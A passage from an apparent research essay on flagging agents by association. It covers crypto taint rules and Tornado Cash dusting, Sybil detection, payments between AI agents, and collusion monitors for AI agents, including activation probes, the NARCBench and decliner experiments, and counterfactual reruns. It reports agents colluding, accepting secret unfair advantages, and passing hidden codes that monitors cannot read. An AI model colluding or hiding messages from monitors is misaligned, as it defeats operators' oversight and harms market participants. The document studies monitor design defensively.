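The three rules were built to follow money, and FIFO seems defensible for that purpose, since a theft victim may have a claim to a particular coin even if its holder is innocent. None of the rules can show whether the holder did anything wrong.

Haircut and FIFO have no counterpart for messages between agents, because copying a message doesn't use it up. An agent that reads a malicious instruction in one document can pass it in full to a hundred others. Labels on messages therefore tend to spread as they would under the poison rule, unless the monitor checks whether the harmful content was passed on.

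### The dusting of August 2022

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. As Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a user deposits a fixed sum, say 100 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), in a pool with other people's deposits and gets a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw the same sum to a different address. The public record shows a payment from the pool but not who made the deposit.

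On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. According to the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), more than $7 billion had been laundered through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers known as the Lazarus Group.

Within days, someone used Tornado Cash to send well-known people small sums they had not asked for, a practice known as *dusting*. According to Kitco's *Tornado Cash saga escalates as popular influencers get banned* (2022), more than 600 addresses received money, including those of Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, and Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the exchange Coinbase. Most reports put each payment at 0.1 ETH, so reaching all of them took only about 60 ETH.

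Some services then blocked the recipients. The Block's *Aave says on-chain wallet address censorship would require DAO consensus* (2022) reports that Sun and the newsletter writer Anthony Sassano lost access to the website of Aave, a lending service. Aave screened visitors with a tool from the compliance company TRM Labs. In a statement quoted by ForkLog, Aave said the tool flagged every wallet that had interacted with Tornado Cash after the sanctions, even "dusted" ones. Aave blamed a misconfiguration and restored access within days. The block covered only the website, so people with enough technical skill could still reach their funds without it.

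This was almost pure guilt by association, because the recipients had sent nothing, accepted nothing and had no way to refuse. The graph also showed the wrong counterparty. The edge ran from Tornado Cash to the recipient, and the pool hid the person who had picked the recipient.

A different taint rule would have changed the outcome. Suppose a wallet holding 100 ETH was dusted with 0.1 ETH. Under the poison rule, all 100.1 ETH are tainted. Under haircut, each coin is about 0.1% tainted, which is below any sensible minimum. Under FIFO, the owner can spend the first 100 ETH with no taint at all. But an attacker could send more than dust, so a threshold on the amount only makes framing someone more expensive. Whether the recipient solicited the money is a better test, though a blockchain doesn't record that.

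### What the Treasury and the courts decided

The Treasury addressed dusting in an FAQ on September 13, 2022, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022). It said that the regulations "technically" applied to these payments, but that it would "not prioritize enforcement" over late reports from recipients who had no other connection to sanctions. In *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*, the law firm Ropes & Gray read this to mean that recipients still had to file a report and might need a licence to touch the funds.

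So the link alone created a duty to file paperwork, and the Treasury reserved enforcement for people with some further connection. That is roughly the right approach, but the paperwork is still a burden on 600 people because a stranger chose them, and an attacker can impose it on as many people as it can afford to pay.

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions in court. None of the rulings turned on dusting:

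- In August 2023 a federal district court in Texas ruled for the government in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023).
- On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling. Willett's opinion holds that the mixer's unchangeable programs are not the "property" of any foreign person, so the Treasury had no power to block them.
- On March 21, 2025, the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list. The notice from its sanctions office, OFAC (2025), kept one of the developers, Roman Semenov, on it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) told the district court that the case was now moot.
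- The district judge ruled anyway. As Keely (2025), in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, reports, the judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions.

These rulings settled who can own software but did not decide how much a payment reveals about the person who receives it. According to Willett's opinion, nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to money laundering. One of the plaintiffs, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. So even a deliberate deposit in a mixer is far from proof of a crime, though it is much better evidence of one than receiving dust.

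Evidence about a person's own role can support much stronger conclusions. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, another mixer. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found the forensic evidence linking the operator to the service reliable enough.

### Fake identities and small communities

Defences against *Sybil attacks*, in which one attacker runs many fake identities, deal with unwanted links by assuming that attackers can't get many of them. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) explains that an attacker can create any number of fakes and link them to each other at will. Links between fakes and honest users, called *attack edges*, are supposed to be scarce because honest users have to agree to them.

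In SybilGuard, from 2006, a trusted node and a suspect each trace random paths through the network, and the suspect is accepted if enough of the paths meet. Paths that start among the fakes rarely leave them, because few links connect the fakes to the rest of the network. SybilRank, from 2012, uses score propagation but spreads trust instead of suspicion. The operator gives a stock of trust to accounts it has vetted, and in each round every account passes its trust to its contacts in equal shares. SybilRank must stop after a small number of rounds, because with unlimited rounds an account's share of trust would depend only on how many links it had. It then divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result.

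Under this assumption, such a defence guarantees a limit on accepted fakes that depends on the number of attack edges, not on how many fakes the attacker creates. If the limit is seven fakes per attack edge, an attacker with five such edges gets at most 35 fakes accepted, whether it creates 100 or 100,000.

The guarantee weakens if attack edges are easy to create. Cao and Yang point out that fakes can solicit many links to real users, and *Íntegro* (2017) notes that simple social engineering is enough. Such links are probably even easier to get from agents in an open market, because answering strangers is part of their job.

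Defenses that use a social network to find fake accounts can also misclassify honest users. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) showed that these schemes, though they look different, all work by detecting the local community around a trusted node. An honest group with few outside links therefore looks like a group of fakes.

This method can rank honest agents as low as fake ones. Suppose 100 agents with ten contacts each hold 1% of the trust apiece. Ten more agents all deal with each other, and a single link joins them to the large group. In each round, the agent at the large group's end of that link sends about an eleventh of its 1% across. After seven rounds, the ten agents together hold just under 0.6% of the trust, or 0.06% each, which ranks them far below everyone else. The result is the same whether they are fakes or the agents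 of a small firm that mostly work with each other.

Real networks often have such groups. The review *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) reports that these methods perform worse the more community structure there is among honest users. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) adds that the schemes assume trust can reach the whole honest network quickly, and that measurements of many social networks contradicted this assumption. An operator can also vet one member of each community and start trust from that member, but it must first know that the community exists.

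SybilRank has nevertheless worked in practice. *Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes its deployment at Tuenti, a Spanish social network. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most likely fake deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts Tuenti inspected because of user reports. That still leaves about 20,000 accounts that did not deserve suspension, and if most of them were in isolated communities, some of those communities could have fared very badly.

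SybilRank's 90% precision may not have lasted, either. Íntegro tries to predict which real users will befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a later deployment at Tuenti, Íntegro's precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been 10% or lower in at least part of that comparison.

A platform can also defend itself without labelling accounts. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues (2012) distinguish Sybil detection from *Sybil tolerance*, which uses the graph and past transactions to limit what an attacker can gain from having many identities. For example, a market for agents could cap the total credit available to all new agents that connect to it through the same link. An honest newcomer would then start with a low credit limit, a much milder penalty than being flagged.

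### Payments between AI agents

Agents already pay each other on public blockchains, mostly through a protocol called x402. An agent asks a server for something, such as a data file, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token worth a dollar. A third party called a *facilitator* then submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

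The largest study so far is by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* They counted 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million over 280 days on Base, a blockchain associated with Coinbase. They then sorted the payments by what the record could prove:

- 21.2% were fictitious. Either a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets.
- 63.8% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, typically ones with the same funder.
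- 15.0% went to someone outside any cluster that Ling and colleagues could identify.

In one cluster, a funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 dollars each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which returned 98% of the money to the funder. In a simple payment graph, the hub would look like a seller with 337 frequent customers.

It is hard to tell who made a link in this data because the blockchain lists the facilitator as the sender, although the facilitator only relays the payment. If a monitor kept facilitators as nodes in its graph, a thief and an honest agent would be two steps apart just because the same company had relayed their payments. Ling and colleagues therefore leave facilitators out and identify the payer from the signature.

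Funding is an assigned link, and it reveals little about the agents. An operator faking demand funds many wallets from one source, but so does a legitimate company that manages wallets for its customers' agents. Ling and colleagues insist that a shared funder never proves shared control. If one customer's agent steals, the shared funder is no reason to suspect the company's other customers.

Several other signs of fraud in human markets don't indicate fraud among agents. Honest agents also make automated payments of fixed, tiny amounts at high frequency. Throwaway wallets are a poor sign too, since only about 2% of the wallets making fictitious payments were active on just one day, compared with 73% across the network. Ling and colleagues found the time of day more useful. Wallets that paid advertised services mostly followed a day-night rhythm, while those making fictitious payments were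 active almost evenly around the clock. This difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85, although an honest agent that works through the night would still look like a fake.

Sybil defences would probably do badly here as well. Ling and colleagues found that the payments form separate stars, each a hub with its own payers. Among the 40 largest hubs, a typical pair had no payers in common. Trust placed in one star would hardly reach the others, so honest agents in those other stars would rank alongside fake ones.

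Dusting agents with unwanted payments, however, would be easy. Reproducing all the payments in the study would cost about $356,000 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators covered those fees. At that rate, the fees for dusting 100,000 agents would total about $260. The largest facilitator has charged per payment since January 2026, which raises the cost somewhat. But if a market flagged agents for receiving money from a known thief, the thief could still cheaply shut down its honest rivals.

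There is no evidence yet on how often a monitor of agent payments flags honest agents. Even finding the agents is difficult. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of the same kind. Estimates of the total number of payments also vary greatly. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) gives a low count of 432,913 payments on Base, drawn from a narrower set of records than other estimates. Most of the value in those payments moved in circular transfers on a single day.

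Ling and colleagues trained models on human judgements of how suspicious a payer's behaviour looked. The models flagged 87.8% of the 457,400 payers that belonged to no known cluster, or about 400,000. The 95% interval is only 0.2 percentage points wide, but it accounts for sampling error, not for incorrect flags. Nobody has true labels to check the flags against, and Ling and colleagues warn that the annotators may have shared a stereotype of what fake traffic looks like. Even if every flag were correct, the flags would indicate faked demand, not stealing or leaking data.

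Controlled tests provide better labels. *Agent Money Benchmark* compares every payment with the seller's quote, what the seller delivered and the agent's expense report. With those records, a monitor can distinguish an agent that a seller tricked into paying twice from one that hid a payment. These are records of what the agent did, but a public payment graph contains only the payments.

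## Collusion, and agents who were asked and refused

Collusion, such as price fixing, takes at least two agents, whereas one agent can leak a password alone. The relation between colluding agents is therefore part of the offence, and a monitor looking for collusion has to examine pairs and groups. Guilt by association is different because it uses the relation in place of evidence of what an agent did.

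Comparing two agents' records can give strong evidence of a connection that neither record shows alone. Suppose two selling agents each charge an unusually high price on 10% of days. If they set their prices independently, both prices should be high on about 1% of days. If both are high on 8% of days, something connects the two sellers. The connection could still be innocent, such as a supplier that charges them both more on those days.

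*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of collusion with two conditions. The members of a group must have communicated, directly or through others, and every member must have taken a harmful action. A stricter version adds that the members would not have acted this way without the communication. The paper drops that condition because a monitor usually can't rerun events without the message. Without it, two agents that discuss deliveries and separately cheat their customers could count as colluding. Both versions require a harmful action by every member, so neither covers a decliner, an agent that received an instruction to collude and refused.

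### One price rise, four explanations

Suppose agents A and B sell printer paper for $20 a box in the same online market.

| Case | What happens | Do A and B exchange messages? | Do both prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | A proposes that both charge $24, and B agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel conduct | Their supplier charges $4 more, and each passes it on | No | Yes |
| Honest coordination | A customer asks them to share a courier, and both add the $4 fee | Yes | Yes |
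| Mere contact | A proposes that both charge $24, and B refuses | Yes | No |

Collusion and honest coordination produce the same edge in the graph and the same prices in this case, so the monitor can't tell them apart without knowing what the messages were about.

In cartel cases, US courts do not treat parallel prices alone as proof of an agreement, because competitors with the same costs and customers often make the same pricing decisions independently. Courts also look for evidence such as a record of a meeting, or a price rise that would have made no sense for a firm acting alone. This caution matters even more for AI agents, because copies of one model can make the same choice without communicating.

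Parallel conduct can still do harm. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves meetings or messages, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves. It cites a simulation in which independent pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. A market operator can respond to such prices without accusing anyone. When shipping companies signalled price rises through public announcements, the European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding future prices but did not fine them.

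Cartel authorities use statistical patterns mainly to decide where to look. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators screen bids and prices for warning signs, then audit the firms whose patterns look suspicious enough. Regulators can rely on parallel prices in the screen because they look for the agreement itself in the audit.

### When messages and actions disagree

An audit needs to examine both messages and actions. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran agents through simulated hospital, software and meeting-scheduling tasks in which everyone was supposed to maximise a shared total. They measured actions by each agent's *regret*, the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. A group has an advantage if its average regret is lower than everyone else's. They also had a language model rate the messages for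 signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

The researchers then opened a private channel between two agents with ordinary instructions. The pair's advantage grew with 11 of the 19 models tested, but the message rating rose by a point or more with only two. This could be hidden collusion, though 11 of 19 is close to the half expected if the channel made no difference. Two agents that can talk more may also plan better, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra capacity to communicate.

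The opposite mismatch occurs too. Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose ordinary actions. Nakamura and colleagues call this pattern "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would treat these agents as if they had carried out the plan.

Their audit also assumes that the auditor knows which agents belong to the coalition, but a monitor in a live system has to work that out.

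### NARCBench

NARCBench, a benchmark by Rose and colleagues first released in April 2026, tests whether a monitor can detect a colluding group without knowing its members. The monitor reads the agents' activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on such activations.

The core of NARCBench is 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, from medical ethics to sports. Four agents discuss two options for three rounds and then vote. In the collusion version, two of them have private instructions to push the worse option, and they confer privately before the discussion. In the control version, all four have honest instructions. A probe trained on the committees is also tested on six other kinds of task, including code review and stock analysis, and on a blackjack game in which two players secretly share information.

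The probe gives each agent a score, and NARCBench compares five rules for judging the group. *Peak Suspicion* takes the highest score. *Deception Split* takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest. With scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, both rules give 3. With scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, Peak Suspicion still gives 3, but Deception Split gives only 1.5 because it is meant to detect a pair. The other three rules use the spread of the scores or the activations themselves, including how similar the activations are between agents.

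Detection reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committees for all four models that Rose and colleagues tested, and the best rule for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00 on blackjack. Detection was harder on the other tasks, where the highest AUROC on Llama 3.1 70B was 0.93 and Deception Split caught only 38% of that model's colluding runs at a 1% false positive rate. In a further test, agents approved each other's faulty work without any instruction to collude, and AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73.

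The perfect committee scores are weaker evidence because of how Rose and colleagues selected the runs. They kept only the 36 of 50 collusion runs in which both instructed agents voted for their target and showed some sign of coordinating. This made the labels cleaner but removed any agents that had received the instruction and ignored it. In the remaining runs, the colluding agents were exactly those that had received the instruction, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction.

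Rose and colleagues checked for accidental patterns by training a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents. The probe failed, as it should. But none of those agents had the instruction, so the check couldn't show whether the main probe was detecting the instruction.

### Adding decliners

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, ran the missing comparison. They reused the 50 scenarios with committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, and four rounds of discussion. Anywhere from one agent to all but one could receive special instructions. Besides 1,000 attempts at collusion, they generated 1,900 runs without any:

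- 700 in which no agent had special instructions
- 600 in which some agents coordinated honestly over a private channel
- 300 with decliners
- 150 in which some agents openly preferred the option that colluders would have pushed
- 150 in which the chair publicly said that costs favoured that option

The agents who declined received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, word for word, plus a note that they had decided not to go along. They then refused in the private channel, which the monitor could not see.

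Mohsin and Rahman first trained a probe using the published NARCBench method. It separated colluders from agents that declined to collude with an AUROC of 0.46, which is no better than chance. It separated colluders from honest coordinators with an AUROC of 0.60.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested AcMAS, Xu and colleagues' activation-based detector, whose detection step they rebuilt from the description because the code is not public. The rebuilt detector separated colluders from ordinary committee members well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but reached only 0.57 against decliners. At its own threshold, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary members.

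Suppose an agent invites 20 others to collude, and two accept while 18 refuse. At those rates, the detector would flag about 1.8 of the agents that accepted and 15.3 of those that refused. Only about 10% of the flagged agents would have accepted, about the same share as if the monitor had flagged every invited agent.

Comparing colluders with ordinary members was too easy a test. Mohsin and Rahman trained a simple classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size, without access to the model. It distinguished colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for colluders against decliners was 0.54.

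### From 1.00 to 0.61

As a remedy, Mohsin and Rahman trained a new probe to separate colluders from all five kinds of honest run, including decliners. It distinguished colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

But a decliner's prompt contained a note about refusing that a colluder's lacked. The probe could have relied on the instruction and the missing note without detecting anything about the agent's own decision. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context, then passed the same public messages through the model again. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

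The probe's AUROC fell less in other tests. With the instruction removed, it was 0.75 on a code-review task, 0.77 on committees of Qwen3-32B agents and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. Mohsin and Rahman had said beforehand that 0.75 or less would count as a full replication, so only code review met the standard. Most, but not all, of the signal in these tests came from the instruction.

One objection is that a context without the instruction is unlike anything in the probe's training, which might lower its accuracy for unrelated reasons. A second test avoids this problem by leaving the context unchanged. In some collusion runs, the instructed agents made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of runs in which the agents acted on the instruction. It flagged 5% of runs with decliners, whose prompts contained the note.

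That 59% may be the most worrying figure for a live system, because a real agent that ignores a proposal to collude will have no sentence in its prompt to show that it refused.

### Scoring after the vote

Mohsin and Rahman found another flaw in the usual evaluation. A run counts as successful collusion if every colluder votes for the target, so a monitor that scores the run after the vote has already seen the answer. A simple rule, with no model, that flags a committee whenever anyone votes for the target detected successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.99, but it caught nothing before the vote. The AUROC of the two language models that judged the public conversation fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote. NARCBench's committee scores have the same problem.

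The remedy is to score every attempt before it succeeds or fails. Of the 1,000 attempts, 588 failed, and an operator would presumably want to know about those too.

A monitor that reads only the public discussion has little evidence of collusion before the vote, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued publicly for the target by then. Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label each public message by the option it supported, then trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. The classifier caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. A probe's large lead over such a text monitor doesn't prove that the probe judges conduct better, because it also has access to the private instruction through the activations.

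### Letting the agents decide

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations contain anything about the decision itself. They gave agents the same instruction and invitation and told them that the choice was theirs. By the study's looser standard, which counted either a vote for the target or a private agreement as joining, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. The researchers then trained a *decision probe* to separate agents that joined from agents that refused. Because all the agents had the same prompt, the probe could not succeed by detecting the instruction.

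| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice: agents that joined against agents that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders against decliners, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders against decliners, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The first three rows are AUROCs. The 0.73 is good evidence that some trace of the decision remains when the instruction is gone, but it is a weak basis for a monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the decision probe at first caught 19% of attempts, and it caught 45% after the researchers added several kinds of honest runs to its training. Even at 45%, if one committee in 100 colluded, about 31% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

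The probe's worst false alarms were on honest coordinators. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that it responds more to agreeing in private than to covert intent, so it separates acceptance from refusal better than it separates collusion from legitimate teamwork. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not help.

The probes, however, respond to more than the wording of an instruction. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned agents on colluders' replies, so the goal was in the model's weights and no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. At its original alarm threshold, it flagged every colluding run but also 21% of the honest ones. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

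Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mostly detect an active goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. That would make them useful for finding an agent that an outsider has tampered with, even if they can't establish whether the agent acted. But on recorded episodes of collusion that nobody had instructed, their probe performed at chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

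### Groups of unknown size

Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents collude. In practice, a monitor doesn't know how many agents are colluding, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents. Eight agents can form 254 groups of one to seven members.

A *scan statistic* searches all of them. For each possible group, it calculates:

(group's average score − everyone else's average score) / √(1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*))

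Here *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the size of the group. The square root adjusts for the greater variability of averages over very few agents. For any given size, the group with the largest value consists of the highest scorers, so with eight agents the monitor has to check only seven groups instead of 254.

Suppose five agents have scores of 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0. The value is 1.34 for the top agent alone, 2.19 for the top two, 3.29 for the top three and 2.01 for the top four, so the scan picks the top three. It picks a group even when every agent on the committee is honest, so the operator has to set an alarm threshold using honest runs.

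Mohsin and Rahman adapted this method to their probe scores. Before the vote, the scan identified the colluding group exactly in nearly every attempt, without being given its size, whereas Deception Split failed on larger groups. But the scan depends on the scores, which largely reflected which agents had the instruction. If the third agent in the example had received an invitation and ignored it, a probe that responds to invitations might still give it a 3, and the scan would then include it in the group.

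The timing also supports this. A live alarm based on the highest score caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, usually in the same round the instruction arrived.

Larger groups also make detection harder. For Qwen3-32B on NARCBench's non-committee tasks, Rose and colleagues' best rule had an AUROC of 0.88 with two colluders among four agents. With eight agents, the best AUROC was 0.64 for two colluders, 0.71 for three and 0.74 for four. They know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength.

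### Invitations in an interaction graph

An invitation to collude reflects the behaviour of an agent's neighbours and doesn't show that the agent accepted. A detector that responds to invitations can score well in any test where every invited agent accepts, and then flag honest agents that a colluder approaches.

Mohsin and Rahman did not test graph detectors, so it is uncertain how far their result applies to them, but there is good reason to expect some of the same trouble. A colluder and an agent who declined both have an incoming edge carrying the same invitation, so a detector that passes suspicion along that edge will raise both scores. If the graph records only who contacted whom, refusing can be worse for the agent than staying silent, because the reply adds another edge.

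Unlike the probes in the study, a graph detector with access to message text can use an agent's refusal as evidence, provided the operator logs the channel that carried the invitation. Some graph detectors also train on better comparisons than NARCBench did. In *G-Safeguard*'s training conversations, for instance, agents that read bad messages and resisted them should count as honest examples. But resisting a wrong answer is not quite the same as refusing a secret deal, so a detector trained on one may not recognise the other.

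A tester can easily adapt the study's controls by including decliners, deleting the inviter's messages and edges from the record, and rescoring every agent. If the detector no longer separates agents that accepted from agents that refused, it was relying on the invitation or on the exchange around it. Some decliners should also keep doing ordinary business with the inviter. Otherwise the detector could learn that a single exchange followed by silence means refusal, and flag an honest agent that keeps dealing with the inviter, for example to buy paper.

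Colluders may also approach agents who refuse. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models a secret and openly unfair advantage in a bluffing game if they found a willing partner. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer of secret strategic hints, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempted alliances and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's formed. A monitor that flagged agents for being invited to collude would mostly have flagged Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model in the game that never joined.

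An earlier refusal doesn't clear an agent for good, either. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the secret hints 49% of the time they were offered and a private channel every time. So the monitor needs evidence about each proposal. The agents in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) also sometimes went on colluding after the experimenters replaced their partners.

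An agent that refused to collude may be the best witness a platform has, because its log contains the proposal. Cartel authorities waive large fines in exchange for such evidence. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, even though it had taken part. An agent that refused has not taken part, but if a platform flags every agent that receives a proposal, its owner has a good reason to delete the message and tell nobody.

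## Testing an agent by changing its neighbours

An operator that has saved everything an agent read can run the agent again with one thing changed. For example, it can restart a copy of agent B from Tuesday morning without agent A's message in its inbox, a hundred times if necessary. Researchers on human networks can't do this, because they can't return a person to an earlier moment with no memory of a friend. Every copy of agent B has the same base model, private prompt and memory, so hidden traits can't explain why copies that read the message leak more often than copies that didn't.

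### Removing, replacing and reassigning

The operator can change a message, a neighbour, the agent's own inputs or the way partners are matched. Each comparison estimates a different effect.

| Change | What it estimates | If misconduct falls | If misconduct stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's message and keep everything else | The effect of that message on B at that moment | The message influenced B, so a shared prompt or model is not the whole explanation | That message was not the cause |
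| Put an ordinary agent in A's place | The effect of dealing with A rather than the substitute, over the whole exchange | Something particular to A influenced B | B would have misbehaved with the substitute too |
| Replace B's prompt, or a document it read | The effect of that prompt or document | The misconduct depends on it, and other agents that share it may have the same problem | B misbehaves without it |
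| Assign partners at random, some with a bad record and some without | The average effect of a bad partner | Agents with clean partners behave better, and homophily can't explain why | Bad partners have little influence on average |

Replacing a message with a harmless one of the same length is usually a better comparison than deleting it, because deletion can leave a gap in the conversation that the agent may react to. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists this replacement among four ways to edit what an agent remembers. The others are to repair an earlier error, to insert one, and to keep the words but change their apparent source. In one experiment they describe, relabelling the source of a wrong claim raised the rate at which models openly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. An operator could relabel A's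 messages in the same way to check whether B was responding to their content or would have obeyed anyone it took for its manager.

Replacing the neighbour detects gradual persuasion that no single message explains. It takes more work because the substitute has to answer B's replies, and the two conversations soon differ in many ways.

Random assignment works on a population of agents and needs no saved prompts. It removes the back-door path because hidden traits no longer affect which agents are linked. The operator should classify partners by their record from before the match, because their later behaviour may reflect B's influence on A or a poisoned file that both read in a shared workspace.

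Rare misconduct makes this test slow. In the running example, a round of random matching gives about 100 agents a bad partner. The operator needs roughly 240 such agents, or two to three rounds, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 1% to 5%. The operator needs more if one or two of the ten bad agents do most of the harm.

### Forty leaks in 100 reruns

Suppose B leaked a password after reading a message from A. The operator restores B to the moment before it read the message and runs it 300 times, with these invented results:

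- With A's message and B's own prompt, B leaks in 40 of 100 reruns.
- With a harmless message instead, B leaks in 38 of 100.
- With A's message but an ordinary prompt in place of B's own, B leaks in 2 of 100.

The estimated effect of A's message is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +16. The true effect could be zero, and even 16 points would account for less than half of the leaks. The estimated effect of B's prompt is 38 points, with an interval from 28 to 48. B's prompt is therefore a main cause of the leaks, and A's message did little or nothing.

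The 40 leaks in the first group matter as much as the 38 in the second. B leaked in the original run, so an operator that skipped the first group would treat that leak as certain, compare it with a 38% chance, and conclude that A's message had made a huge difference. Most of that difference would be luck, because B leaks in only 40% of reruns when nothing changes.

These results don't fully clear A. An earlier message from A might still be in B's memory, in which case the operator should remove that too. And if A used the message to ask for the password, it attempted something wrong even though it had no effect. But the edge between A and B is no longer a reason to think A caused the leak, or that isolating A would prevent the next one.

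The prompt result shows that B's prompt caused the leaks, but not that the owner intended them. The owner may have written "send the password to this address", or may have written "publish the full configuration" and forgotten that the configuration contained a password. Either prompt could produce 40 leaks. The ordinary prompt might also have lacked B's permission to send outside email, in which case B stopped leaking only because it couldn't send anything. Changing one sentence at a time would narrow down which part of the prompt caused the leaks, but rerunning B can't show what the owner meant by it.

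Now suppose B had leaked in only 3 of the 100 reruns without A's message. The message would then have an effect of 37 points and the prompt one of 38, which add up to 75 points although B leaks only 40% of the time. The leak needs both causes, so each looks fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such cases with the *Shapley value*, which averages a cause's effect over every combination of the other causes. If B leaks in 1 of 100 reruns with neither the message nor the prompt, the values are:

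- message: ½ × (40 − 3) + ½ × (2 − 1) = 19 points
- prompt: ½ × (40 − 2) + ½ × (3 − 1) = 20 points

The two shares add up to 39, the full difference between having both causes and having neither. In the tool's own check, on a small artificial model that failed only when two steps both went wrong, it assigned the steps 0.44 and 0.45 of a true total of 0.91. The division is a convention for sharing credit. To prevent the failure, the operator could remove either cause.

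### An outsider in the partner's seat

Removing a message shows whether an agent reacted to it, but honest agents also react to messages. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests more specifically for a code that only the intended partner can read.

The setting is a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. Two sellers, A and B, share a secret code. If A's message begins with S, B should hold its price, and if it begins with L, B should lower it. The messages are bland remarks about the market, so nobody can find the code by reading them.

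The test rewords A's message in the prompt that B received, keeping the meaning but changing the first letter. It runs B five times on each version and measures how far B's choices shift, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then measures the same shift for an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has B's role and the public history but not B's private instruction, memory or notes. The score is B's shift minus the outsider's, after a correction for ordinary randomness.

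For example, B might lower its price in all five replies to the original but in only one of five to the reworded version, a shift of 0.8. If the outsider makes the same mix of choices both times, its shift is 0, and the score is 0.8.

Denamganaï ran ten markets under each of five conditions and replayed 40 hours of trading per condition. For comparison, a language model read all the sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

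| Condition | Score (95% interval) | Markets the message reader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| A and B share a reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, and A states its plans openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
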